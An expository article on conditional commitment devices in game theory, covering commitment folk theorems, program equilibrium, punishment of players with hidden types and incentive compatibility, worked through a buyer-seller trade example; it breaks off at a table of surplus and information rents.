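# Conditional commitments between players with private information: which outcomes they can sustain

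## Conditional commitments and hidden types

A conditional commitment is a binding promise whose content depends on what other people have promised. For example, a shop makes one when it advertises a price and promises to match any competitor's, and a buyer makes one by signing a contract that takes effect only if the seller also signs. Game theorists care about such promises because they can make cooperation possible where each side would otherwise do better by not cooperating. If everyone knows everyone's payoffs, players with a rich enough set of conditional commitments can sustain almost any outcome they would all accept.

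Bargainers usually have private information. A buyer, for example, knows what a house is worth to her but can only guess the lowest price the seller would take. Game theorists call this private information a player's type. Hidden types complicate commitments in two ways. A promise may have to depend on facts that only one side knows, and a threat that would deter one type may not deter another.

### Promises that refer to each other

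The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual test case for commitment. Two players each choose to cooperate or to be aggressive. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by being aggressive, whatever the other does, so two sensible players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

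An unconditional promise to cooperate doesn't help, since the other player then takes the 4. A natural alternative is to promise "I will do whatever you do". But if both players promise that, the outcome is undetermined, because mutual cooperation and mutual aggression both fit the promises. If one player promises to match and the other to mismatch, no outcome fits. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a commercial version in which two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. They can't both keep that promise, because each price would have to be $50 below the other.

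In a 1971 book, Nigel Howard dealt with the circularity by building an infinite hierarchy of plain actions, rules that respond to actions, rules that respond to those rules, and so on. The construction is sound but cumbersome, and it found few applications. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, keep the rules that respond to actions and assign a payoff to the cases that go wrong. Their main model gives every player the worst payoff in the game when the rules pick out no outcome (as with the holiday plans "I go if you go" and "I go if you don't"), or pick out several with none that everybody prefers. This makes cooperation an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the results depend heavily on the assumed penalty. With four or more players, as they point out, it can support any combination of actions, because the promises can be arranged so that anyone who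 deviates alone triggers the penalty for everyone. The penalty can be worse than anything the players could inflict in the original game.

### Devices that respond to devices

Kalai and colleagues remove the circularity by making each player's commitment depend on the other player's commitment itself, not on the action it selects. Call the underlying game, with its actions and payoffs, the base game. Each player picks a commitment device, or device for short, which is a binding rule that selects the player's action in the base game as a function of the other player's device. Formally, player i has a set of devices D_i, and each device in it has a response function from the other player's set D_j to i's own actions. Once both players have submitted a device, each function has its input and returns one action, so every pair of devices leads to exactly one outcome.

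The commitment game is the game in which the players simultaneously choose their devices. Its equilibria are ordinary Nash equilibria, meaning pairs of choices (possibly random) from which neither player would gain by switching alone.

In the retailers' case, an advertisement becomes a posted price and a rule that responds to the competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and both undercut the other's posted price by $50, the advertisements unambiguously imply that both sell at $450, although this may be bad business for them.

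Kalai and colleagues use a divorce as an example of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a lawyer, and lawyers recognise one another. A tough lawyer is aggressive (a) against everyone. A flexible lawyer cooperates (c) with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive against all others. A spouse can also play c or a without a lawyer. The table gives the resulting actions, player 1's first.

| Player 1 chooses | 2: flexible | 2: tough | 2: plain c | 2: plain a |
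|---|---|---|---|---|
| flexible | c, c | a, a | a, c | a, a |
| tough | a, a | a, a | a, c | a, a |
| plain c | c, a | c, a | c, c | c, a |
| plain a | a, a | a, a | a, c | a, a |

If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3. A spouse who switches to anything else faces aggression and gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. Two tough lawyers, with 1 for each spouse, are also an equilibrium because neither spouse can do better by switching alone, so commitments make cooperation possible here but don't guarantee it.

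The table includes plain options so that a player who declines to commit can still choose an action freely and privately. Kalai and colleagues call a set of devices voluntary if every player can still play the base game as it stands. They formalize this with neutral devices, one for each action. A neutral device selects its action whatever the other player submits, and the other player's devices respond the same way to every neutral device. Without the option not to commit, a result about cooperation might depend entirely on an outsider having removed the tempting actions.

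### How much commitments can sustain

A player will not accept less than the others can force on them. The minmax payoff measures this. Suppose the other player picks the mixture of actions that makes your best reply as poor as it can be; what you then get from your best reply is your minmax payoff:

v_i = min over σ_j of max over σ_i of u_i(σ_i, σ_j),

where σ_i and σ_j are the two players' mixtures and u_i is player i's expected payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above it is 1. A pair of payoffs is individually rational if it gives each player at least their minmax payoff, and it is feasible if some lottery over pairs of actions produces it.

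Kalai and colleagues prove that for any finite two-player game there is a voluntary set of devices whose commitment game has an equilibrium for every feasible and individually rational pair of payoffs. They call this a folk theorem, after the similar result for games that the same players repeat indefinitely. Players who can commit can reach the same payoffs without repeating the game.

The Prisoner's Dilemma makes the theorem look easier than it is, because there a single pair of actions gives both players what they want. Consider instead a game that Kalai and colleagues call fight-or-relinquish:

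| | 2: fight | 2: relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| 1: fight | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| 1: relinquish | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's minmax payoff is 2, and no single cell of the payoff matrix gives both players more than that. A fair coin toss to decide who relinquishes would give each an expected payoff of 5. The players could take turns relinquishing if the game were repeated, but in a one-shot game they need a coin toss that both trust, and there is no outsider to perform it.

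The proof supplies the coin. A device in the construction has three parts: a description x of a lottery over pairs of actions, a number r between 0 and 1, and a fallback action s. If both players submit the same description, the rule adds their two numbers, drops any whole part of the sum, and uses the remainder to draw a pair of actions from the lottery. If the descriptions differ, each player's fallback action goes into effect. In symbols,

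R((x₁, r₁, s₁), (x₂, r₂, s₂)) = f(x₁, r₁ + r₂ − ⌊r₁ + r₂⌋) if x₁ = x₂ ≠ ⊥, and (s₁, s₂) otherwise.

Here f converts a lottery and a number into a pair of actions, and a player enters the blank ⊥ to avoid committing. In fight-or-relinquish, x might be "if the number is below one half, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes; otherwise, they do the reverse". If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, which is below one half, so player 1 gets the 10.

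In equilibrium both players submit the agreed x, draw r uniformly at random, and draw s from the mixture that holds the other player to the minmax payoff. Neither player can gain by deviating. Changing r has no effect, because the remainder is uniformly random whenever one of the two numbers is, whatever the other number is. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery, since either player alone can guarantee that it is fair. Changing x triggers the fallback actions, so the deviator faces the minmax mixture and gets at most the minmax payoff, which is no more than the agreed lottery gives. Changing s alone has no effect, because the fallback actions are used only when the descriptions differ.

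A simpler jointly controlled lottery needs only two envelopes. Each player seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, under a contract that gives an indivisible prize to the first player if the numbers match and to the second if they differ. Either player can make the odds even by picking at random. Players without envelopes can use cryptography. Each openly submits a large integer with either two or three prime factors, and nobody else can tell which until that player reveals the factorisation.

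Punishment sometimes has to be random, which limits how much of each other's commitments players can safely be allowed to read. Kalai and colleagues describe a variant of fight-or-relinquish with two styles of fighting, where one player gains by copying the other's style and the other gains by differing. Each can hold the other to a payoff of 2, but only by choosing between the styles with equal probability. If the deviator's device could read which style the punisher had drawn, the deviator could respond to that style and get a payoff of 3. The construction prevents this because no device in it responds to the other's fallback action.

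With more than two players, the theorem still holds if the punishers can coordinate their random punishment. Outside a narrow class of games, reaching every payoff exactly takes infinitely many devices, but finitely many are enough for lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n. A more practical problem is that each individually rational lottery has a corresponding equilibrium, and two players who aim for different ones submit different descriptions and get the punishment payoffs. Kalai and colleagues think that talking beforehand would usually solve this, as it does when two parties choose which contract to sign. They also concede that their devices are mathematical constructs that may not be "natural" in real life. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), on artificial agents that learn to bargain, adds that the scheme requires agents to reveal their commitment strategies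 or even their source code, which may be impractical.

Source code is the best-known concrete form of a device. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read the other program's text before choosing an action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players submit a program that cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, but if one player changes even a line, the other player's program defects. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in a paper also titled *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article.

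Tennenholtz also proves a folk theorem, but it covers only payoffs that the players can reach by randomising independently of each other. In fight-or-relinquish, if each player relinquishes with probability q, each expects 2 + 6q − 8q². The maximum is 3⅛, at q = 3/8, well short of 5. (Kalai and colleagues report the same figure for their two-style variant.) The gap arises from Tennenholtz's focus on equilibria in which each player submits one definite program, not from the use of programs itself. The jointly controlled lottery needs players who choose their devices at random.

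### Players who know different things

All of this assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. If they don't, they face a regress that resembles the circle of promises. What I do depends on what I believe about your payoffs, on what I think you believe about mine, and on what I think you think I believe about yours. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, saw this regress as the main reason why the theory of such games had made so little progress. He proposed treating the game as if it began with a lottery. Chance draws a type for every player from a probability distribution that all of them know, and each player then sees only their own type. For example, two competing firms that do not know each other's costs are treated as firms whose costs were drawn from a known distribution. The players' beliefs about each other's beliefs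 all follow from this distribution, so they need no separate treatment.

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 version of the paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, compares commitment devices to Harsanyi's types. A well-defined set of devices avoids an endless hierarchy of commitments, just as types avoid an endless hierarchy of beliefs.

A Bayesian game consists of players, a set of actions and a set of types for each player, a probability distribution q over combinations of types (the prior), and a payoff u_i(t, a) for each player i that may depend on everyone's types t and actions a. A strategy specifies an action for each of a player's possible types. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, every type of every player maximizes its expected payoff, given the other players' strategies and the probabilities it assigns to their types.

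A player's expected payoff in such a game depends on the stage at which it is calculated. Ex ante, nobody knows any type, and a player averages over all combinations of types. At the interim stage, each player knows their own type and averages only over the others'. Ex post, all the types are known, and a player averages only over any randomness in the actions. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguish six notions of efficiency, according to the stage at which one measures welfare and whether one allows for the players' incentives.

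The object to evaluate is no longer a pair of actions or a lottery over such pairs. It is an outcome rule: a plan μ that assigns to every combination of types t an action profile, possibly a random and correlated one. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, who study commitments between computer agents with private information, define feasible payoffs in these terms. The payoff of type t_i under a rule is

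x_i(t_i) = E[u_i(t, μ(t)) | t_i],

and payoffs are feasible if some outcome rule produces them. Feasibility in this sense is a generous standard. An outcome rule may use every player's type, as though somebody could see them all.

Commitments can partly make that fiction true, as an example from the 2010 paper shows. A treasure lies in one of three places, each equally likely, and it takes two people to dig it up. Player 1 lives at the first place and knows whether the treasure is there. Player 2 lives at the second and knows whether it is there. They cannot talk, and each must choose one place to go at the same time. Their best plan is for each to stay at home if the treasure is there and otherwise go to the other's home. They then meet at the treasure if it is at either home but miss it if it is at the third place, so they succeed with probability 2/3. They cannot do better because a player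 who finds nothing at home cannot tell which of the other two places has the treasure.

Each player now has two devices. The stubborn device sends its owner home whatever the other player's device is. The flexible device sends its owner to the other player's home if the other's device is stubborn, and to the third place if it is flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at home and the flexible one if not. When the treasure is at one player's home, that player's stubborn device and the other's flexible device send them both there. When it is at the third place, both players choose the flexible device and go there, so they succeed wherever the treasure is.

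The players conveyed their information through their choice of devices, without sending messages. They could do so because they chose their devices at the interim stage, after learning their types, and because each device responded to the other. If they had to commit ex ante, their choices could reveal nothing. Both players in this example want to meet at the treasure, so neither has any reason to choose a misleading device, whereas a buyer or a seller might.

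### A buyer, a seller and four combinations of types

In this example, a seller owns a single good that a buyer might want. The good is worth either 20 or 100 to the buyer, and parting with it costs the seller either 0 or 80. These two numbers are the players' types. All four combinations are equally likely, so the types are independent.

In the base game of this trade example, the seller may hand over the good or keep it, and either side may pay the other any amount. They act simultaneously. The buyer's payoff is the value of the good if she receives it, minus her net payment to the seller. The seller's payoff is that net payment, minus his cost if he hands over the good.

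Without commitments, the buyer doesn't pay and the seller keeps the good. A payment lowers the payer's payoff by its full amount, whatever the other side does, and handing over the good costs a high-cost seller 80. A seller with cost 0 neither loses nor gains by giving the good away, so keeping it is still weakly dominant. Suppose the good is worth 100 to the buyer, the seller's cost is 80, and the proposed price is 90. This is again a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gains 10 if both perform, but the seller gains 90 if he keeps the good and the buyer pays anyway, and the buyer gains 100 if she takes the good without paying.

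Suppose for now that both types are known. Each player's minmax payoff is 0, since the worst either can do to the other is refuse to trade. A trade is therefore individually rational if its price lies between the seller's cost and the buyer's value, and a pair of simple devices sustains any such price p. The seller's device hands over the good, and the buyer's device pays p, if the other player's device is the matching one. Otherwise the seller's device keeps the good and the buyer's pays nothing. A player who submits any other device gets at most 0. The devices need no lottery, because the punishment is refusing to trade, which requires no randomising.

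| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Prices that commitments sustain | Surplus from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 to 20 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | none | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 to 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 80 | 80 to 100 | 20 |

The highest expected surplus any outcome rule can yield is (20 + 0 + 100 + 20)/4 = 35. The price affects only how the players divide the surplus. Under any rule that reaches 35, the good changes hands in exactly the three combinations where the buyer values it above its cost. Such a rule is ex post efficient, which means that, given the actual types, no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off.

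Suppose the players always split the difference, trading at prices of 10, 50 and 90. Ex post, the buyer gains 10, 50 and 10 at these respective prices. At the interim stage, a buyer with value 100 expects 30, the average of 50 and 10, while a buyer with value 20 expects 5. Ex ante, the buyer expects 17.5. The seller expects 30 with cost 0 and 5 with cost 80, which also gives 17.5 ex ante, so the two ex ante payoffs add up to 35.

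When types are hidden, the players can no longer simply write these devices down. The price of 50 is meant for a buyer with value 100 and a seller with cost 0, and neither player knows that they are in this case. The buyer could reveal her value through her choice of device, as the treasure hunters revealed what they knew, but she might prefer the price meant for a buyer with value 20.

*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) shows which part of the known-types result still holds in general when types are hidden and players commit at the interim stage. Players can reach exactly the feasible payoffs that meet two conditions. The payoffs must be incentive compatible, so that no type gains in expectation by being treated as another. They must also be interim individually rational, so that every type gets at least what it could secure against one punishment chosen without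 knowledge of that type. It remains to check whether any outcome rule worth the full 35 can meet both conditions.

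## Working out how far a player of unknown type can be punished

Interim individual rationality, one of the two conditions in Forges's theorem, depends on how harshly the other players can punish, through their devices, a player who rejects the agreement. The minmax payoff measures this when types are known, but the limit is harder to work out when types are hidden, because the punishers don't know which type they are punishing and the deviator doesn't know everything about the punishers.

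### The definition

Suppose player j deviates. The other players' devices then carry out a punishment policy τ, a possibly random and correlated choice of actions. The policy may depend on the punishers' own types, written t_−j, but not on j's type t_j. In the form that DiGiovanni and Clifton use, player j's payoffs are interim individually rational if there is a single policy τ such that, for every type t_j,

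x_j(t_j) ≥ max over a_j of E[u_j(t, a_j, τ(t_−j)) | t_j].

The right-hand side is what type t_j gets from its best reply to the policy. It is an expectation because the deviator knows neither the punishers' types nor the actions they will draw.

The punishers must first fix one policy, and the inequality must then hold for every type of the deviator. If they could choose a separate policy for each type, the problem would be the same as punishing a deviator whose type is known.

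### One punishment for every type

Suppose the deviator is of type A or type B, and a single punisher chooses between two actions, L and R. Whatever the deviator does, type A gets 0 against L and 4 against R, and type B gets 4 against L and 0 against R.

A punisher who knows the type can hold either one to 0, by playing L against A and R against B. An agreement that gives each type a payoff of 1 is then easy to enforce. A punisher who doesn't know the type can only choose L with some probability λ, which leaves A with 4(1 − λ) and B with 4λ. These add up to 4 whatever λ is. The enforceable pairs are therefore the non-negative ones with

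x_A + x_B ≥ 4,

and (1, 1) is no longer among them. To hold A to 1, the punisher must play L at least three quarters of the time, and to hold B to 1, at most one quarter.

Punishment is no easier when one type is much more likely than the other. Suppose 99 deviators in 100 are of type A, and the punisher always plays L. Type B then gets 4 by deviating, so an agreement that offers B only 1 is not an equilibrium, however rare B is.

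Type A's minimum payoff in this game depends on what B gets. If the agreement gives B 4, it can give A nothing, but if it gives B only 1, it must give A at least 3. Forges and Salomon (2014), in *Bayesian Repeated Games and Reputation*, describe this geometrically. The acceptable payoffs form a "corner set", with one lower limit for each type, when types are known, but generally not when types are hidden.

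### Running the test

For a finite game and a proposed set of payoffs, the test is to search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. This is a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

1. Choose a player j, and list j's payoff for every combination of types and actions.
2. Treat the punishers' probabilities τ(a_−j | t_−j) as the unknowns. For each combination of the punishers' types, they must be non-negative and add up to 1.
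3. For every type t_j and every action a_j, write down the inequality Σ q(t_−j | t_j) τ(a_−j | t_−j) u_j(t, a_j, a_−j) ≤ x_j(t_j), where the sum runs over the punishers' types and actions.
4. Look for a solution. Any solution is a punishment policy that the devices can use. If there is none, player j has a type that would gain by deviating, whatever the others do.

The same steps then apply to each other player, with a separate policy for each. For the pair (1, 1) above, the inequalities are 4(1 − λ) ≤ 1 and 4λ ≤ 1, and no λ satisfies both.

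To map out all the enforceable payoffs, give each type a weight w(t_j), with the weights adding up to 1, and find the policy that minimizes the weighted sum of the types' best-reply payoffs:

M(w) = min over τ of Σ w(t_j) · max over a_j of E[u_j(t, a_j, τ(t_−j)) | t_j].

Payoffs are enforceable exactly when their weighted sum is at least M(w) for every choice of weights. With equal weights on A and B, M is 2, which again gives x_A + x_B ≥ 4. The weights only trace the boundary and don't depend on how likely each type is.

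### Punishers with secrets of their own

Private information can also make punishment harsher. Suppose the punisher has one of two equally likely types, and the deviator earns 1 for guessing which. A deviator who knows the type can secure 1, but the punisher can hold one who doesn't to an expected payoff of 1/2 just by keeping the type hidden. An agreement that gives this player 0.6 is therefore enforceable only if the punisher's type stays hidden.

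DiGiovanni and Clifton give a less artificial example. One country can make a sneak attack on either of two places in another country, only one of which is a weak point. Attacking the weak point gains the attacker z, and attacking the other place loses it more than z. If the attacker thinks each place is equally likely to be the weak point, it expects to lose by attacking, so the option to attack is worth nothing unless it knows where the weak point is, in which case the option is worth z. Contracts that reveal the punisher's type to everyone, like those of Peters and Szentes, remove the protection that the attacker's ignorance provides.

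The protection matters only if the punisher's type directly affects the deviator's payoff, as in these two examples, or if the players' types are correlated. Many economic models instead assume independent types and private values, meaning that each player's payoff depends only on the actions and that player's own type. The deviator then cares about a punisher's type only because it may influence the punisher's action. A punishment that varies with the punisher's type looks random to the deviator, and the punisher could have randomized anyway. Forges and Salomon note that in this case hiding everyone's types can therefore only weaken punishment.

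### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is to use the known-types minmax payoff, which can be too low or too high. Both errors can occur in a game that combines the two examples, where the punisher chooses L or R as before and the deviator also guesses the punisher's type for a prize g. If types are known, a deviator of either type can secure g. If they are hidden, the guess is worth g/2 on average, and a punisher who plays L half the time holds both types to 2 + g/2. The known-types figure is therefore too low when g is below 4 and too high when g is above 4. For a prize of 1, it is 1, but an agreement that treats both types equally must give each of them 2.5. For a prize of 6, it is 6, but 5 each would be enough.

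Another mistake is to tailor the punishment to the deviator's type, often by implicitly assuming that the deviator's device reveals it. The device need not reveal the type, because every type can deviate to the same device, such as a plain refusal to commit.

Punishers may, however, use any information their own types give them about the deviator's type. In the example with types A and B, the punisher's type might be a signal that matches the deviator's type three times in four. If the punisher plays L on the signal for A and R on the signal for B, each type of deviator faces the action meant for the other type only a quarter of the time and gets 1 on average, so the agreement (1, 1) is enforceable again. The definition allows for this because it averages over the punishers' types conditional on the deviator's type.

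With three or more players, how far the deviator can be punished also depends on whether the punishers can pool what they know. Suppose two punishers each have one of two equally likely types, independently of each other. The first must declare whether their types are the same or different. The deviator gets 0 if the declaration is right and 1 if it is wrong. The punishers can hold the deviator to 0 if they share their types, but otherwise the first can only guess, and the deviator gets 1/2 on average. The definition assumes that they share their types. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that the punishers must reveal their types to each other and, in general, keep them from the deviator.

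If punishers cannot pool their types, each one's action can depend only on that player's own type, which makes the test stricter. If they also have no common source of randomness, the inequalities contain products of the punishers' probabilities, so the test is no longer a linear programme. With two players there is only one punisher, so neither restriction matters.

### Punishing over many rounds

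The problem of keeping several types' payoffs low at once first arose in the study of repeated games. Suppose two players play the same game endlessly and care about their average payoffs. Only the first player knows her type, but the second player sees every action. He can track what each of her possible types would have earned so far from the actions played. Since he can't tell which type she is, he has to keep all of these payoffs low to punish her.

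Such an account is a vector payoff, meaning a payoff with several components. *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (Blackwell, 1956) studied when a player can force the long-run average of a vector payoff towards a given set, whatever the opponent does. Such a set is called approachable. Perchet (2011) defines a set as approachable if the player can ensure that, after some stage and with high probability, the average always remains close to it.

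Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, uses Blackwell's result to define individual rationality for the informed player. The uninformed player can hold every type to its payoff x(t) simultaneously if and only if, for every choice of weights w on the types,

Σ w(t) x(t) ≥ min over τ of max over a of Σ w(t) u(t, a, τ).

If the condition fails for some weights, then whatever the uninformed player does, at least one type can get more than its x(t).

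The right-hand side resembles M(w), but the maximum is outside the sum. This means that all types have to act alike in Hart's condition, while each type chooses its own best reply in M(w). Types have to act alike because one that acts differently from the others over many rounds reveals itself, and the punisher can adjust. Separate best replies can't do worse than a common one, so M(w) is at least as large as the right-hand side, and a one-shot punishment is never stronger than a repeated one.

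Forges and Salomon give two examples. In each, one informed player of type h or l chooses top or bottom, while the punisher chooses left or right. In the first, type h earns 1 if the actions are top and left, type l earns 1 if they are bottom and right, and every other payoff is 0. A punisher who acts once and plays left with probability λ leaves h with λ and l with 1 − λ, so the two payoffs must add up to at least 1.

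Over many rounds, the punisher can hold both types to an average payoff of 1/4. If the deviator plays top in a steady fraction f of the rounds, the punisher can learn f and then play left with probability 1 − f. Either type then gets f(1 − f) on average, which is at most 1/4. Blackwell's theorem extends this limit to deviators who vary their behaviour. The deviator does best to hide her type by playing top half the time, whichever type she is.

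The payoffs in the other example are as follows.

| Deviator's type and action | Punisher plays left | Punisher plays right |
|---|---|---|
| h, top | 1 | 2 |
| h, bottom | 0 | −1 |
| l, top | −1 | 0 |
| l, bottom | 2 | 1 |

Type h always does better with top and type l with bottom. The punisher can settle on left after seeing top and on right after seeing bottom, so in the long run each type gets 1, the same as if the punisher had known the type from the start. In a single round, h gets 2 − λ and l gets 1 + λ, which add up to 3.

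The next table compares the three cases. The conditions for hidden types apply in addition to those for known types.

| Example | Known types | Hidden types, one round | Hidden types, endless rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | each at least 0 | x_A + x_B ≥ 4 | x_A + x_B ≥ 4 |
| h and l, first example | each at least 0 | x_h + x_l ≥ 1 | √x_h + √x_l ≥ 1 |
| h and l, second example | each at least 1 | x_h + x_l ≥ 3 | nothing further |

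Repetition doesn't help against types A and B. Their actions don't affect their payoffs, so the two types can behave identically and keep the punisher from learning which one it faces.

The one-round condition applies to players who use devices to choose a single action. A lower limit taken from the literature on repeated games may be too low for them, in which case an agreement that relied on it would fail. Endless repetition and one-shot commitment can therefore sustain different payoffs when types are hidden, even though they sustain the same payoffs when types are known.

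### Punishments that work on every type

Much of this difficulty disappears if one punishment is the worst for every type. Forges and Salomon call this a uniform punishment. It holds each type of the deviator to its own known-types minmax payoff v_j(t_j), even though the punishers don't know which type they face. With independent private values, the interim test then reduces to checking x_j(t_j) ≥ v_j(t_j) separately for each type, which doesn't require a linear programme. The one-round and endless-rounds conditions also coincide.

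The main example is a public good game. Two members of a university department each value having a departmental representative on a committee at 1, and one representative is enough. A member who attends loses free time worth θ, which is private information. If the other member stays away, a player gets 1 by attending and θ by staying away, so the best reply gives the larger of the two. If the other member attends, the player can stay away and get 1 + θ. Staying away is therefore the harshest punishment, whatever the punished player's θ. It holds a player whose time is worth 1/2 to a payoff of 1, and one whose time is worth 3 to a payoff of 3.

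A uniform punishment can also be a mixture of actions. In another example, taken from a 1992 paper by Koren, one type of player 1 gets 3 if both players choose c, 1 if both choose d, and 0 if they differ. Player 2 can hold this type to 3/4 by choosing c with probability 1/4. The other type of player 1 gets 3 from c and 1 from d, whatever player 2 does. No punishment can push that type below 3, so the same mixture holds both types to the lowest payoffs player 2 can force.

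Forges and Salomon say that auctions and oligopoly models often have uniform punishments too. These punishments make calculation easier, but they also affect whether an agreement exists. *Feasibility and individual rationality in two-person Bayesian games* (2014) considers agreements in which one player has private information and sends a signal about it, after which both players must still approve the outcome. Such an agreement may not exist, but one does if the uninformed player has a uniform punishment against the informed one.

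The trade example has uniform punishments on both sides, because the buyer can hold either type of seller to a payoff of 0 by refusing to trade, and the seller can do the same to either type of buyer. An outcome rule therefore passes the punishment test if all four types expect a payoff of at least 0.

These limits apply to a player's expected payoff when she knows only her own type, so a rule can satisfy them even if it sometimes leaves her worse off than if she had not traded. Suppose a buyer with value 20 always pays 10 but receives the good only if the seller's cost is 0. She gains 10 half the time and loses 10 half the time, so her expected payoff is 0. This is acceptable because she chooses her device before she knows the seller's cost, and the device binds her afterwards.

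Splitting the difference passes the test because every type expects at least 5 if all types report truthfully. The threat of refusing to trade is therefore strong enough to support this outcome. Whether the players would report truthfully is a separate question.

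## Checking that players would report their types truthfully

If the players in the trade example split the difference, a truthful buyer with value 100 expects to gain 30. If she behaves as a buyer with value 20 would, she loses the trade with the high-cost seller but pays the low-cost seller only 10. She then gains 90 half the time, or 45 on average, so she does better by lying. Likewise, a seller with cost 0 expects to gain 30 if he is truthful and 45 if he pretends that his cost is 80.

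If the players adopt this rule anyway and report whatever benefits them, they lose part of the surplus of 35. In one equilibrium, the buyer always claims a value of 20 and the seller is truthful. They trade at 10 whenever the seller's cost is 0, and the expected surplus is 30. In another, the high-value buyer and the low-cost seller each lie with probability 3/5, and the expected surplus is 20.

### Why punishment doesn't help

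The threat of refusing to trade can't prevent these lies. The seller's device punishes a buyer who submits an unexpected device, but half of all buyers have value 20, so the seller expects to see their device. When a buyer with value 100 submits it, the seller's device receives the same input as it would from an honest buyer with value 20, so it has to respond in the same way. A harsher punishment wouldn't help, because the lie doesn't trigger it. The seller's device could refuse to trade with everyone who submits the low-value device, but this would also change the outcome for honest low-value buyers.

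The same applies whether a device contains an explicit report of its owner's type or the choice of device itself signals the type, as it did for the treasure hunters. Here, reporting a type means submitting whatever a player of that type is supposed to submit.

Commitment does rule out a more elaborate lie, which Forges and Salomon illustrate with Koren's example. In this example, player 1's favourite action is c and player 2's is d. An accommodating player also wants to match the other's action, while a stubborn one doesn't care about matching. Under the agreed rule, two accommodating players toss a coin between c and d, an accommodating player facing a stubborn one plays the stubborn player's favourite, and two stubborn players each play their own favourite.

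An accommodating player who claims to be stubborn gets 3 against an accommodating opponent but 0 against a stubborn one. With binding commitments, reporting truthfully is better as long as the opponent is accommodating with probability at most 1/2. If the players instead repeat the game forever without commitments, this limit falls to 1/5, because a liar who finds that the opponent is stubborn can stop pretending, accept the punishment and still get 3/4, whereas a commitment device would bind the liar to the false report.

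### The inequality and the test

An outcome rule μ is incentive compatible if, for every player i and every pair of different types t_i and s_i,

x_i(t_i) ≥ E[u_i((t_i, t_−i), μ(s_i, t_−i)) | t_i].

The left-hand side is what type t_i gets by reporting truthfully, and the right-hand side is what it gets by reporting s_i while everyone else is truthful. The false type s_i appears only inside the rule, because the player still has type t_i's preferences over outcomes and beliefs about the others.

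To test a proposed rule:

1. Choose a player, a true type t_i and a false report s_i.
2. For each combination of the other players' types, find what the rule does after the report s_i, and calculate what that is worth to type t_i.
3. Average these payoffs, using the probabilities that type t_i assigns to the others' types.
4. Compare the average with x_i(t_i). If it is higher, the rule fails.
5. Repeat for every other pair of types, in both directions.

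A player with k types has k(k − 1) inequalities, so the trade example has four in total. We can find the best rule, instead of testing a given one, by treating the rule's probabilities and payments as unknowns. The inequalities are linear in these unknowns, so we can put them in the same linear programme as the punishment inequalities and maximize the expected surplus.

The test also covers arrangements in which nobody reports a type, such as a long exchange of offers and counteroffers. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, explain why. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a coordinator could ask each trader confidentially for their valuation, work out what they would have done in the game, and carry out the result. A trader who could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained in the original game by playing as though they had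 the valuation they falsely reported, which equilibrium rules out. Every equilibrium outcome is therefore also the outcome of some truthful rule, a result known as the revelation principle. So if no truthful rule reaches a surplus of 35, no choice of devices made after the players learn their types can reach it either.

The inequality assumes that a player can lie. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows that the inequality is no longer needed if players can prove their types and make the proof conditional on each other's devices.

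### The price of honesty in the trade example

Call the buyer with value 20 and the seller with cost 80 the weak types, since they have the least to gain from trade, and call the other two the strong types. Let P be the probability that a weak buyer gets the good, and M her expected payment, so that her payoff is 20P − M. A strong buyer who imitates her gets 100P − M, which is 80P more. Truthfulness therefore requires

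x(100) ≥ x(20) + 80P.

Economists call this extra payoff an information rent. It is what the strong type must receive for not hiding its strength.

Under efficient trade, a weak buyer gets the good whenever the seller's cost is 0, so P is 1/2. She can refuse to take part, so her payoff must be at least 0, and the strong buyer must then get at least 80 × 1/2 = 40. Likewise, a seller with cost 0 who claims a cost of 80 sells half the time and makes 80 more per sale than a seller whose cost really is 80, so he must also get at least 40.

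Each player is strong half the time, so the buyer and the seller each have an expected rent of 20. These rents add up to 40, but trade creates only 35. No prices can make up the missing 5, because prices only move money from one player to the other.

The gap depends on the numbers. If the good were worth 27 or 107 to the buyer, instead of 20 or 100, the rents would still be 40 but the surplus would be 40.25, and efficient trade would be possible.

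### The best rule that passes

To lower the rents, a rule has to let weak types trade less often, so that strong types gain less by imitating them. The table shows what each combination of types contributes if it always trades.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Added to expected surplus | Added to expected rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 100 | 80 | 5 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | −15 | 40 |

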